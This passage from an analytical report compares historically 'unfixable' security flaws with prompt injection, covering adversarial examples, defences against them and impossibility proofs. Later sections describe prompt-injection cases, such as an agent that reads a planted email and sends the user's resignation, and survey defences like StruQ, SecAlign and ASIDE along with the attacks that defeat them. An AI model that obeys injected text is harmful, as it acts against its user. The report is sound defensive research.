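Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014. Suppose a classifier simply multiplies each colour value in a picture by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If an attacker may change every value by at most $\varepsilon$, the total can move by as much as

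$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Each change is tiny, but a typical picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the sum can be large. The team argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this for the same thing to happen.

#### Defences that failed on re-examination

Researchers quickly proposed defences, and most did well in their inventors' tests. Defensive distillation, from 2015, reduced the success rate of attacks on one set of pictures from 95% to 0.5%. Within about a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had designed attacks that succeeded against it almost every time.

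In 2018 Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. An attacker usually finds a harmful change by calculating the gradient, which measures how much the network's answer changes when each colour value changes. Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless or hard to calculate. Pictures that could fool the network still existed, and an attacker could find them by estimating the gradient another way. The team defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

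Published defences kept failing despite the earlier warnings. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated all thirteen of the defences they examined. Most of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but had still overestimated how well their defences worked. They had an incentive to stop looking once their own attacks failed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have since defeated many defences for language models.

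#### Adversarial training and certificates

Both of the defences outside Athalye's group of seven trained the network on adversarial examples. The best-known version, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017, solves two problems at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that maximizes the error $L$ between the output of the network $f_\theta$ and the correct label $y$, with no colour value changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to reduce that error on average. In practice, the computer attacks each batch of training pictures and then trains the network on the altered pictures, which takes several times as long as ordinary training. The network learns to resist changes up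 to size $\varepsilon$, but it may have little resistance to larger changes or to other kinds, such as rotation.

Adversarial training improves measured results but offers no guarantee, because a better attack might lower the score. Certified defences do offer one. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter refined in 2019, the program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common classification. A small change to the picture shifts all the noisy copies slightly, which can alter only a limited share of the votes. If at least a share $p$ of the copies receives the winning label, no change smaller than

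$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 84\%$, for example, $R$ is about 0.5. Apart from a small sampling error, this holds against every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented.

However, these guarantees cover only very small changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the 2019 method could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures against changes within a radius of 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture, would move each colour value by about a third of a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The standard ImageNet test for uncertified defences allows changes of up to four steps per value, twelve times as large.

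Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, say that certification eventually proved more productive than the arms race over particular attacks. Certification does provide stronger evidence, since a cleverer attack can't break a correct proof. But the claim overstates its practical benefit, because adversarial training still provides most of the protection against input changes of the size usually tested.

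#### How well the best models do

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four strong attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's models, published up to 2024, with ordinary models not trained to resist attacks. In these tests, 8/255 means that the attack may change each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny pictures in ten and a hundred categories.

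| Test | Defended models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.3% under attack, so the attack changed about one in five of its correct answers. Madry's original method scores about 44% under AutoAttack, so the gain over seven years was large. But the most robust model still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, nearly thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model.

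Part of that difference comes from comparing models of different designs. Where Bunzel could match a defended model with an ordinary one of the same design, the defended model was less accurate by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100. A company that sorts millions of harmless photographs would have little reason to accept such a loss.

Even the scores under attack may be somewhat too high. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested another group of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and their scores were typically 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under a single widely used attack. AutoAttack is fixed in advance, so an attack designed for one model might lower that model's score further.

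#### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some researchers have argued that nobody can get rid of them. In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved that they are unavoidable for certain kinds of data, under assumptions about how the pictures are distributed. The same year, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Their invented data contains one strong clue, which is right with probability $p$, and many faint clues that are almost always right when combined but that an attacker can reverse with small changes. Any classifier that makes errors at a rate of at most $\delta$ on ordinary data then has an accuracy under attack of at most

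$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

The accuracy losses on RobustBench are consistent with this, but they don't prove that photographs work the same way. Human vision is some evidence that they don't, because people label ordinary pictures accurately and barely notice the changes that defeat a network. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system and use it to design a picture that fools them. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated in 2024 that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures levels off at about 90%, because some of the permitted changes alter what such a tiny picture shows.

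Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem after thirteen years, with a partial mitigation that many users don't consider worth the loss of accuracy. Few crimes on the public record have relied on them. One reason is that a classifier usually just returns a label, so an attacker gains little by fooling it. Another is that cruder tricks often work. When Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had escaped a commercial detector, they found simple alterations such as cropped or blurred logos rather than calculated changes to pixels.

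### The cases side by side

| Case | Who called it unfixable, and when | Sense of the claim | What people did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone control tones | Gilbertson, in Rosenbaum's article, 1971 | Too expensive | Moved the signals to a separate channel | Removed wherever networks made the change |
| SS7 | No single well-known claim | No fix within the present design | Filtered messages, began moving to newer protocols | Still open |
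| Office macros | No prominent claim | Too expensive for customers | Blocked macros in internet files from 2022 | Contained |
| checkm8 | axi0mX, 2019 | Units already sold | Sold phones with corrected chips | Outlived, though newer chips have another such flaw |
| Rowhammer | Phoenix's discoverers, 2025, about existing memory | Units already sold | Added extra refreshes, then a counter for each row | Open in existing memory, possibly removed where the counters are used |
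| Perfect virus detection | Fred Cohen, 1984 | Impossible in principle | Accepted imperfect detection, restricted programs | Proof stands, harm partly contained |
| Adversarial examples | Shafahi and colleagues, 2018, for certain data | Impossible in principle, under assumptions | Adversarial training, certificates for small changes | Still open |

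## What separates the flaws that were fixed from those that were not?

A flaw can survive for two largely separate reasons. Either nobody has a workable fix, or a fix exists and people haven't adopted it. SQL injection had a fix on the day it was disclosed, but programmers still introduce the flaw into new products. Office macros went without a workable fix for about two decades, and once they had one, malicious use fell by two-thirds within months.

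### Dates and delays

The table gives dates for ten classes of flaw. Containment that stops most attacks counts as a near-complete fix, which is why Office macros qualify. A blank means no date is defensible. Gaps are differences between calendar years, counted to 2026 where the wait continues.

| Class | Disclosed | Near-complete fix | Fix became the default | Measured decline | Years to a fix | Years from fix to default |
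|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone control tones | 1971 | 1976 | Late 1980s | | 5 | About 12 |
| Memory flaws | 1972 | 2015 | 2019 (new Android code) | 2022 (Android) | 43 | 4 |
| Office macros | 1994 | 2016 | 2022 | 2022 | 22 | 6 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | | | 0 | |
| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | 2000 | 2008 (Django) | 2021 (Google) | 0 | 8 |
| SS7 | 2008 | | | | 18 so far | |
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | | | | 13 so far | |
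| Rowhammer | 2014 | 2024 | | | 10 | |
| Meltdown | 2018 | 2018–19 | 2018–19 | | About 1 | 0 |
| Spectre | 2018 | | | | 8 so far | |

Some of these dates need explaining. *Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999) dates the first macro virus, a researcher's demonstration, to December 1994. In 2016 Microsoft gave companies an optional setting that blocked macros in files from the internet. CERT/CC's first warning about cross-site scripting, in February 2000, already recommended encoding. The web framework Django began escaping output automatically in its 2008 release. The SS7 date is when Tobias Engel demonstrated that outsiders could use the system to locate phones.

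The 43-year wait for a fix to memory flaws ends with the first stable version of Rust. The wait is zero if checked languages older than C count as a fix. Even Rust is only a near-complete fix. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports memory flaws in Rust's core libraries, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger.

Only three classes of flaw have a measured decline, and two of those measurements come from Google's own products. The decline came three years after the default changed for memory flaws in Android, and less than a year after it changed for macros. The 13-year gap for cross-site scripting means little because the two dates concern different organisations. Meltdown has no date of decline because nobody had documented any attacks.

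Counts of reported flaws can't fill these blanks. Christey (2007) warned in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* that such counts vary with researchers' skill, their tools and each vendor's disclosure habits. AI has made the problem much worse, so a class of flaw could have been shrinking in 2026 even as its count rose. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by 21 major organisations in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before April. Known exploitation had not risen to match, according to Business Report's *AI is uncovering software security flaws at a record pace*.

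### Most classes waited for a cheaper fix

For nine of the ten classes, somebody knew a remedy, whatever its drawbacks, within a few years of disclosure, and often before it. The telephone company had run a separate signalling channel in the 1920s, but rejected the idea in the 1950s as too expensive and difficult. Some manufacturers' chips already checked permissions early enough to prevent Meltdown. Microsoft could have deleted the macro language, and processors without speculative execution can't leak data through wrong predictions. Adversarial examples are the exception, because nobody can build a classifier that resists them, whatever drawbacks they accept.

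Some of those remedies would have removed what customers were paying for, so it matters whether the flaw was a by-product of the system or came from what made it valuable. Nobody wanted a visitor's surname to become part of a database command, so developers lost nothing when they stopped it. Word's macros, by contrast, were useful to both offices and virus writers because they could do so much. Muttik notes that someone could have written a virus for the older Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, but its macro language was so simple that the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen. Microsoft eventually found that most customers could do without macros in files from the internet. Nobody has found a part of processor prediction that customers could similarly do without.

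Memory flaws are a serious counterexample to this explanation. Rust kept nearly all of C's speed without relying on the unchecked pointers that had seemed for decades to be its source, so the speed did not depend on the danger. A judgement that a flaw is inseparable from a system's value may only reflect the designs people have tried so far.

The factor that fits the table best is whether anyone could write an exact rule that a machine can check. A database driver can identify which characters came from the visitor. Each pointer has a range of valid addresses, and each page of kernel memory is off limits to ordinary programs. Enforcing these rules doesn't require judging what anyone meant. For an image classifier, the rule would have to be something like "give the same answer whenever a person would see the same thing", and nobody can express that in a form a computer can check. Adversarial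 training uses a limit on colour changes as a substitute. Spectre falls in between because its rule, "leave no measurable trace", is easy to state, but checking it requires a complete account of everything on the chip that affects timing.

In this sample, an exact rule looks necessary for a near-complete fix, but it is clearly not sufficient. Operators could require a cryptographic signature on every SS7 message, and they haven't. Non-executable memory enforced an exact boundary between code and data, but attackers got around it by reusing code that was already allowed to run.

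Once a rule exists, how soon a flaw is fixed depends largely on how hard the rule is to apply. The NCSC's 2023 list included 70 out-of-bounds writes and 44 use-after-free flaws known to have been exploited, compared with six SQL injection flaws and four cross-site scripting flaws. The agency rated changing the programming language, the main remedy for memory flaws, as the hardest countermeasure. Part of the difference in these counts must come from attackers' preferences, though, since a memory flaw often gives control of a whole machine.

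The tradeoff between mitigating a flaw and fixing it also changes over time. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) points out that mitigations continually slow software and drain batteries, which a real fix can end. When Chrome's developers rewrote a QR code generator in Rust, they could remove the sandbox around it, and it ran 20 times faster. Google's security team has since used AI, under human supervision, to help translate giflib, an old C image library, into Rust without loss of speed, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). If such projects become routine, the objection that old C code is too expensive to rewrite will be much weaker.

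### Why defaults matter more than patches

Christey describes a sequence that recurs across products. Developers rush out a patch for the one reported input, attackers find variants that bypass it, and the common flaws disappear only when the developers rework the code systematically.

Simple arithmetic explains why the early patches achieve so little. In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for $T$ hours has found that particular bug with probability

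$$P = 1 - e^{-T/M},$$

where $M$ is the billion hours. With ten million hours, the defender finds thousands of bugs but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson's text gives 10%, apparently an arithmetical slip; the lower figure strengthens the argument.) Reaching 90% would take 2.3 billion hours. Anderson's suggested escape was a single change that removes many bugs at once, such as a compiler that prevents stack overflows.

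Such changes spread fastest when a few organisations control the default. Microsoft could block macros from the internet without anyone else's agreement. Between Windows XP and Vista, it also banned strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking its length, and similar functions. The NCSC cites an estimate that this reduced vulnerabilities by 41%. Google could set the language policy for new Android code, but by Vander Stoep's count of net lines, its programmers did not add more Rust than C++ until 2025. Nobody has that control over SQL injection, which thousands of separate developers can introduce, or over SS7.

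A new default can also move attackers elsewhere. Macro attacks declined much more than malicious email as a whole. IBM found 93% less spam with macro documents in 2023 than a year earlier, but Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that campaigns using disk images, archives and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% as macros declined.

The speed at which people replace old systems only partly explains which flaws were fixed. Android's memory flaws declined even though most of its old code stayed in place. Fast replacement helps only when the replacement lacks the flaw. Owners replaced their processors several times without escaping Spectre, because the new ones also execute instructions speculatively, and newer memory chips were more prone to Rowhammer than the old ones.

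### Who pays and who gains

Anderson argued mainly that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology. The evidence came partly from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

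An explanation based on incentives fits several cases in the table. The American telephone company was losing revenue to blue boxes, and the remedy also gave it faster connections. Only the vendor of a file-transfer program can prevent a SQL injection flaw in it, but the buyers bear most of the damage. An operator that tightens security on its SS7 network mostly protects other people's conversations. But incentives can't explain Spectre, because Intel and AMD had strong commercial reasons to fix it and still have no complete fix.

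Two internet security measures outside the sample also provide evidence, since researchers can measure how widely each has been adopted. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and for decades they accepted these announcements without checking them, so one network could attract another's traffic by accident or on purpose. Under RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks then have to reject announcements that conflict with the record, as NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) explains.

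LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America, reports that valid records covered 14% of IPv4 routes in 2019 and 51% in 2025. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the share at 60.3% in February 2026. Much of the change depends on a few large organisations. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that Chinese coverage rose from 4% to 81% within months. In *ru-RPKI-ready*, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that 47% of the address blocks without a record could get one with minimal technical effort, and that just ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7%.

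DNSSEC has spread much more slowly. It adds signatures to the records that turn a name such as example.com into a network address, and the top level of the system has had signatures since 2010. CircleID, citing Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, reports that in 2025, 36% of users' lookups went through a service that checks signatures, but only 7% of domains had a working signature to check. APNIC (2025) also lists internet providers that are switching the checks off, and says the case for checking is unclear to some providers.

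Incentives probably explain part of the contrast. An RPKI record protects the traffic of whoever publishes it. A domain owner who adopts DNSSEC does extra work and risks making the site unreachable through a mistake, while the protection goes to visitors whose providers check the signatures. This fix has existed for fifteen years and reached only one domain in fourteen. In the Netherlands, where owners had financial and other incentives to sign, about 60% of .nl domains were signed by 2023, and CircleID (2023) tentatively credits the incentives. RPKI and DNSSEC also differ in technical difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of incentives.

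### The limits of ten famous cases

Ten cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example, and several factors tend to occur together. The cases also aren't independent. SQL injection and cross-site scripting have similar causes and affect many of the same programmers, and much of the evidence for two of the classes comes from Google.

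The result also depends on how flaws are grouped. This report counts Meltdown as a success and Spectre as a failure, but someone who treated them as a single class of speculative leaks would record only a failure. Someone who knows that engineers fixed a flaw can also easily decide that it had an "exact rule". A fair test would have people score unfamiliar flaws on these factors without knowing the outcomes, but nobody seems to have tried that.

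The most serious weakness of this comparison is that it includes only famous flaws. A flaw that engineers removed quietly leaves little to write about. Format-string flaws, in which a C program treats a user's text as layout commands, were well known when Christey wrote in 2007, but they don't appear in the list of 25 dangerous weaknesses that the NCSC analysed for 2023. Few people outside the field remember them. Leaving out such cases makes the record look too pessimistic. Other omissions make it look too optimistic. Some flaws were never fixed and were forgotten when their products disappeared, and people have probably forgotten many confident promises of a fix that never came. Nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger.

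### Which claims of unfixability lasted

The narrowest claim, that nobody can patch the units already sold, has held up best. It remains true of the early Switch consoles, the iPhones vulnerable to checkm8 and the memory modules vulnerable to Phoenix.

Claims that no fix exists within the present design have held up nearly as well. McIlroy and colleagues were right about software defences against Spectre, and the telephone company had to change its signalling. Cohen's impossibility proof also stands, but it ruled out only perfect virus detection.

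Claims about cost have held up worst. Szekeres and colleagues' view that safer languages were unrealistic held for about six years, and the telephone company's rejection of a separate channel held for about two decades. Both judgements were reasonable at the prices of the time but failed as forecasts because prices changed. Gilbertson's claim about blue boxes held up better because Gilbertson specified a price and a number of years.

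## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw?

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and both begin when a developer joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. SQL injection has a complete fix, but prompt injection may never have one, because language models and databases process that string very differently.

### A model has only next tokens

Databases have always executed commands separately from storing or comparing values, so parameterised queries only had to make sure that a visitor's text was handled as a value. David C argued in December 2025 that a language model offers nothing comparable. Software cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. It has no separate operations for obeying a sentence and merely reading one. Both a developer's request to summarise an email and every sentence in that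 email affect the prediction.

A defence therefore has no existing boundary to enforce. Researchers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise the developer's text, or mark the data, but David C sees all of these in-model defences as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it.

This argument is strong evidence that today's models lack a boundary between instructions and data, but much weaker evidence that engineers can't add one to future models. Nothing in a byte of computer memory marks it as part of a program or part of a photograph either, yet chip designers added a boundary by making some memory non-executable.

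### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a user with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority.

Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. Customers of a shared computer could run a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing records were also stored. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler used its own permission to write the output over the records.

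This kind of confusion can be fixed cleanly. The customer gives the compiler the output file's name along with permission to write to it. The compiler then uses the customer's permission for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. The programmer can arrange this because different lines of code write the two files, so it is always clear whose request each line serves.

A language model has no such lines. It infers from the text whose request it is serving, and an attacker may have written some of that text. David C therefore argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the damage. This argument is convincing for the model itself, but the software around the model can still check permissions in the old way, which is largely what the NCSC recommends.

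### Scams and drive-through restaurants

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which people also don't expect to eliminate. In one of its demonstrations, a user asked an agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". It wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

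That is a lower standard than a complete fix, but a reasonable one for many jobs, since companies employ people who sometimes fall for scams. The comparison with people understates the risk, though, because an attacker can often test a trick thousands of times on an exact copy of a widely available model, which a fraudster can't do with a human victim. A trick that works may then work on many users' agents.

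Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) why a drive-through worker wouldn't hand over the cash drawer just because a customer's order included a request for it. The worker knows what customers normally ask for, has procedures to follow, and can ask a manager when something seems wrong. Schneier and Raghavan attribute part of language models' gullibility to training that makes the models overconfident and eager to please, which companies could change, but they say real resistance will require "fundamental advances in AI science".

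The essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but it also says that nobody knows whether a model can be immune if commands and untrusted input share a channel. The second claim is better supported. It means that no fix exists within the present design, and that whether one is possible in principle is an open question.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Pant and colleagues offer a proof instead of an analogy. It uses the formula from the first section, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$, which gives the lowest error rate an ideal observer can achieve when guessing from a model's internal state whether trusted or untrusted text produced it.

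Suppose a model has only three internal states, A, B and C. Trusted text leads to A 98% of the time and to B 2% of the time. Untrusted text leads to C 98% of the time and to B 2% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.98 + 0 + 0.98) = 0.98, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.98) = 0.01.$$

The observer is certain in states A and C, has to guess in state B, and is wrong 1% of the time overall. With a TV of 0.9998, the observer would be wrong 0.01% of the time.

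An observer can have an error rate above zero without any attack succeeding. An observer who treats every B as untrusted would never mistake an attacker's text for the developer's, and would instead ignore one in fifty genuine instructions. However, attackers don't write average text, and an attacker who found wording that led to state A would pass for the developer every time. Pant and colleagues expect the observer's error to approach 50% as attackers spend more on computing, but they don't prove this.

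The proof assumes that the states overlap in deeper layers, but their evidence for this comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared its internal states for 300 texts from collections of developers' prompts and 300 messages from users. The gap between the groups was widest about a quarter of the way through the model and then narrowed. However, they measured the gap with maximum mean discrepancy rather than TV, and two distributions with no overlap can still score below the maximum on that measure. The groups of texts also differed in topic and style, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give better evidence of overlap. They found that models internally represent the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

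The rest of the proof concerns what the model does with untrusted text. Models pass information between tokens through attention, in which each token draws on the others with different weights. If the model gives any weight to an email at the token where it decides whether to use a tool, the email has some influence on the decision. A model that gave the email no weight couldn't summarise it. Training can teach the model to resist harmful influence, but only on a finite number of examples, while an attacker can choose among endless phrasings.

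This means nobody can certify such a model from its training alone, though every such model won't necessarily fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on two small models, both refused the harmful requests every time, although the attacks changed the wording of the replies.

As the first section noted, the proof doesn't apply to some other designs. Engineers can already build one of these around existing models by letting separate software control what the model is allowed to do.

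Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe by the time it reaches the model.

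The main idea can be illustrated by giving each prompt a danger score and counting it as safe if the score is below 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If these prompts get closer and closer to one with a score of exactly 0.5, a continuous wrapper must leave that prompt unchanged too, even though it isn't safe. Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics with the proof checker Lean.

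A prompt exactly on the threshold may do no harm, though. Showing that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires a further assumption, roughly that danger rises faster near the threshold than the wrapper can reduce it.

Continuity is also a strange requirement for a security filter. Text consists of separate tokens with nothing halfway between them, and a filter may block one prompt while passing another that is almost identical. Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover such filters. It also doesn't cover training, changes to the model's design, checks on the output or human review. Their version for finite sets of prompts doesn't require continuity, but it shows only that a complete wrapper must turn some different prompts into the same one, as a filter does deliberately when it replaces every suspicious prompt with a blank one.

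The danger score also does not take into account who wrote the text. The theorem is about filtering unsafe prompts in general, and it would apply equally to a model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate. It is a good reason to distrust anyone selling a rewriting filter as a complete fix, but it is weak evidence about whether prompt injection can be fixed.

### Building separation into the model

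Unlike the NCSC, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, see prompt injection as the same kind of flaw as telephone tone attacks, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They propose the same remedy, an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. Ordinary software joins the two inputs with reserved separators, after deleting any copies of those separators from the data so that an attacker can't forge them.

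StruQ puts separators between the instructions and the data, which resembles a parameterised query. The model still has to learn what the separators mean, so Chen and colleagues trained it on examples in which the data contained a stray instruction and the answer ignored it. This stopped nearly all hand-written attacks, but the strongest automated attack succeeded more than half the time. They describe StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

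**Instruction hierarchies** extend the idea to several levels. The model learns to rank the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above text returned by tools. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI used this approach in GPT-4o mini.

*SecAlign* (2024) instead trains the model on injected prompts to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that follows the injected instruction. A program can produce these prompts by joining existing texts, so nobody has to write or label them by hand.

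These methods leave the model's design unchanged and depend on what it learns, which may not be the intended rule. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a SecAlign-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 on school mathematics problems. The model solved 92% of them when each problem appeared alone, but only 2% when the prompt first showed one solved example. It often answered the example instead of the question. The training had apparently taught it something closer to "follow the earlier instruction" than "follow the user".

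Other researchers put the label into the numbers the model computes with. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the same token normally gets the same embedding no matter who wrote it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second learned list that marks which of four privilege levels the text has.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. They take its numbers in pairs and apply the rule

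$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a),$$

which preserves the information but gives the same word a different embedding when it is data. The surrounding software decides which text to rotate according to where it came from, so an attacker can't change the label by clever wording.

Zverev and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal states. With either method, the classifiers recovered it perfectly at the input. Deeper in the model, they recovered the label from segment embeddings only about as well as in an ordinary model, but they recovered ASIDE's label more reliably. When the team used unrotated embeddings for injected instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself helped protect the model.

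Their tests covered only single exchanges in which the software could identify the data in advance. Agents have proved harder. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to a newer model that uses tools, the model almost entirely lost the ability to call them.

Shilov and colleagues' method reduces the attention a model gives to untrusted text. A model has many attention heads, each of which weights earlier tokens differently. Their training gives each head a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weight of untrusted text before the model rescales all the weights to add up to one. If a head would otherwise give equal weight to a user's request and an injected line, a gate of 0.01 reduces the line's share to $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. Other heads can keep their gates near 1, so the model can still read the text. The method adds only 46,080 numbers to a model with 70 billion parameters.

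It resisted attacks much better than SecAlign, but an attacker with full access to the model could still reach a 50% success rate with about three times as much computation. The gates never close completely, so the proof by Pant and colleagues still applies.

Pant and colleagues overstate what ASIDE does when they cite it as "exactly" the kind of separation that their theorem calls for. ASIDE guarantees a correct label at the input. After that, the labelled text goes through the same attention as everything else, and training determines what the model does with the label. None of these methods yet gives the guarantee that makes parameterised queries a complete fix.

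### A boundary without a grammar

Optimists can point out that programmers also had to add the separation between commands and data to many SQL systems after they were first built. MySQL gained the feature behind parameterised queries only in 2004, and telephone companies spent decades sending control tones on the same lines as callers' voices. Researchers have been working on prompt injection only since 2022, and the methods for labelling text inside models are newer. Four years without a complete fix would not have been unusual for most of the flaws that engineers eventually removed.

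The best answer is that SQL has a grammar, so a command such as the earlier phone number lookup is complete before the database receives the surname. Requests to an agent are often incomplete. If someone asks an agent to read the landlord's email and deal with it, the email determines what needs doing. The agent therefore has to interpret the email, whereas parameterised queries are safe because the database doesn't interpret the value.

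Supporters of separation can reply that it doesn't require a grammar for English. The software can label the text that came from the landlord, and that label can be exact even if the language is not. This is a good reply for summarising or translating, where the text should never determine what happens next. Shilov and colleagues limit their claim to such tasks, noting that others, such as installing a software package, legitimately involve following outside instructions.

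*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on separating instructions from data. It describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Labelling the email as data doesn't establish whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals.

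One test of existing detectors used thousands of pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which said the agent was authorized to act in one version and made a neutral request in the other. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely distinguish them, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Meta built those detectors to find planted commands, so the scores show a gap in coverage more than a malfunction.

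Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give an impossibility argument. If an agent can't check whether the approval is real, it sees the same evidence from an honest employee and a fraudster, so it must pay the refund with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It then pays the fraudster with probability $q$ and refuses the honest employee with probability $1-q$. These two error rates add up to one however the agent is trained.

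But the argument fails if the agent can check, for example by looking for a signed approval in the company's records or asking the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved uncheckable cases will always exist, although they expect them to become more common as agents gain independence. Human clerks have the same problem, and companies usually solve it with a verification procedure rather than by looking for clerks who can detect lies.

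Much of this disagreement depends on how broadly people define prompt injection. If it means that a model obeys a command in text it was only supposed to process, it is the same kind of flaw as SQL injection, and no known result rules out a fix in a differently designed model. If it includes every false statement that leads an agent to do something harmful, it includes ordinary fraud. Separating instructions from data can't end fraud, and it didn't for databases, which still accept false addresses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open question whether current definitions of separation capture these nuances.

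### How it compares with the historical cases

The factors that helped explain earlier outcomes give a mixed picture for prompt injection.

| Factor | Prompt injection in 2026 | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| By-product or part of the system's value | Partly its value, because users want agents to act on what they read | Office macros |
| Exact rule that a machine can check | Available for the source of a text and for permitted actions, but not for how far a text should influence the model | Adversarial examples |
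| Difficulty of applying the known remedies | Moderate for simple tasks, high for general-purpose agents | Memory flaws before Rust |
| Control of the default | A few companies train the leading models, but thousands of developers decide what agents can reach | Android for models, SQL injection for applications |
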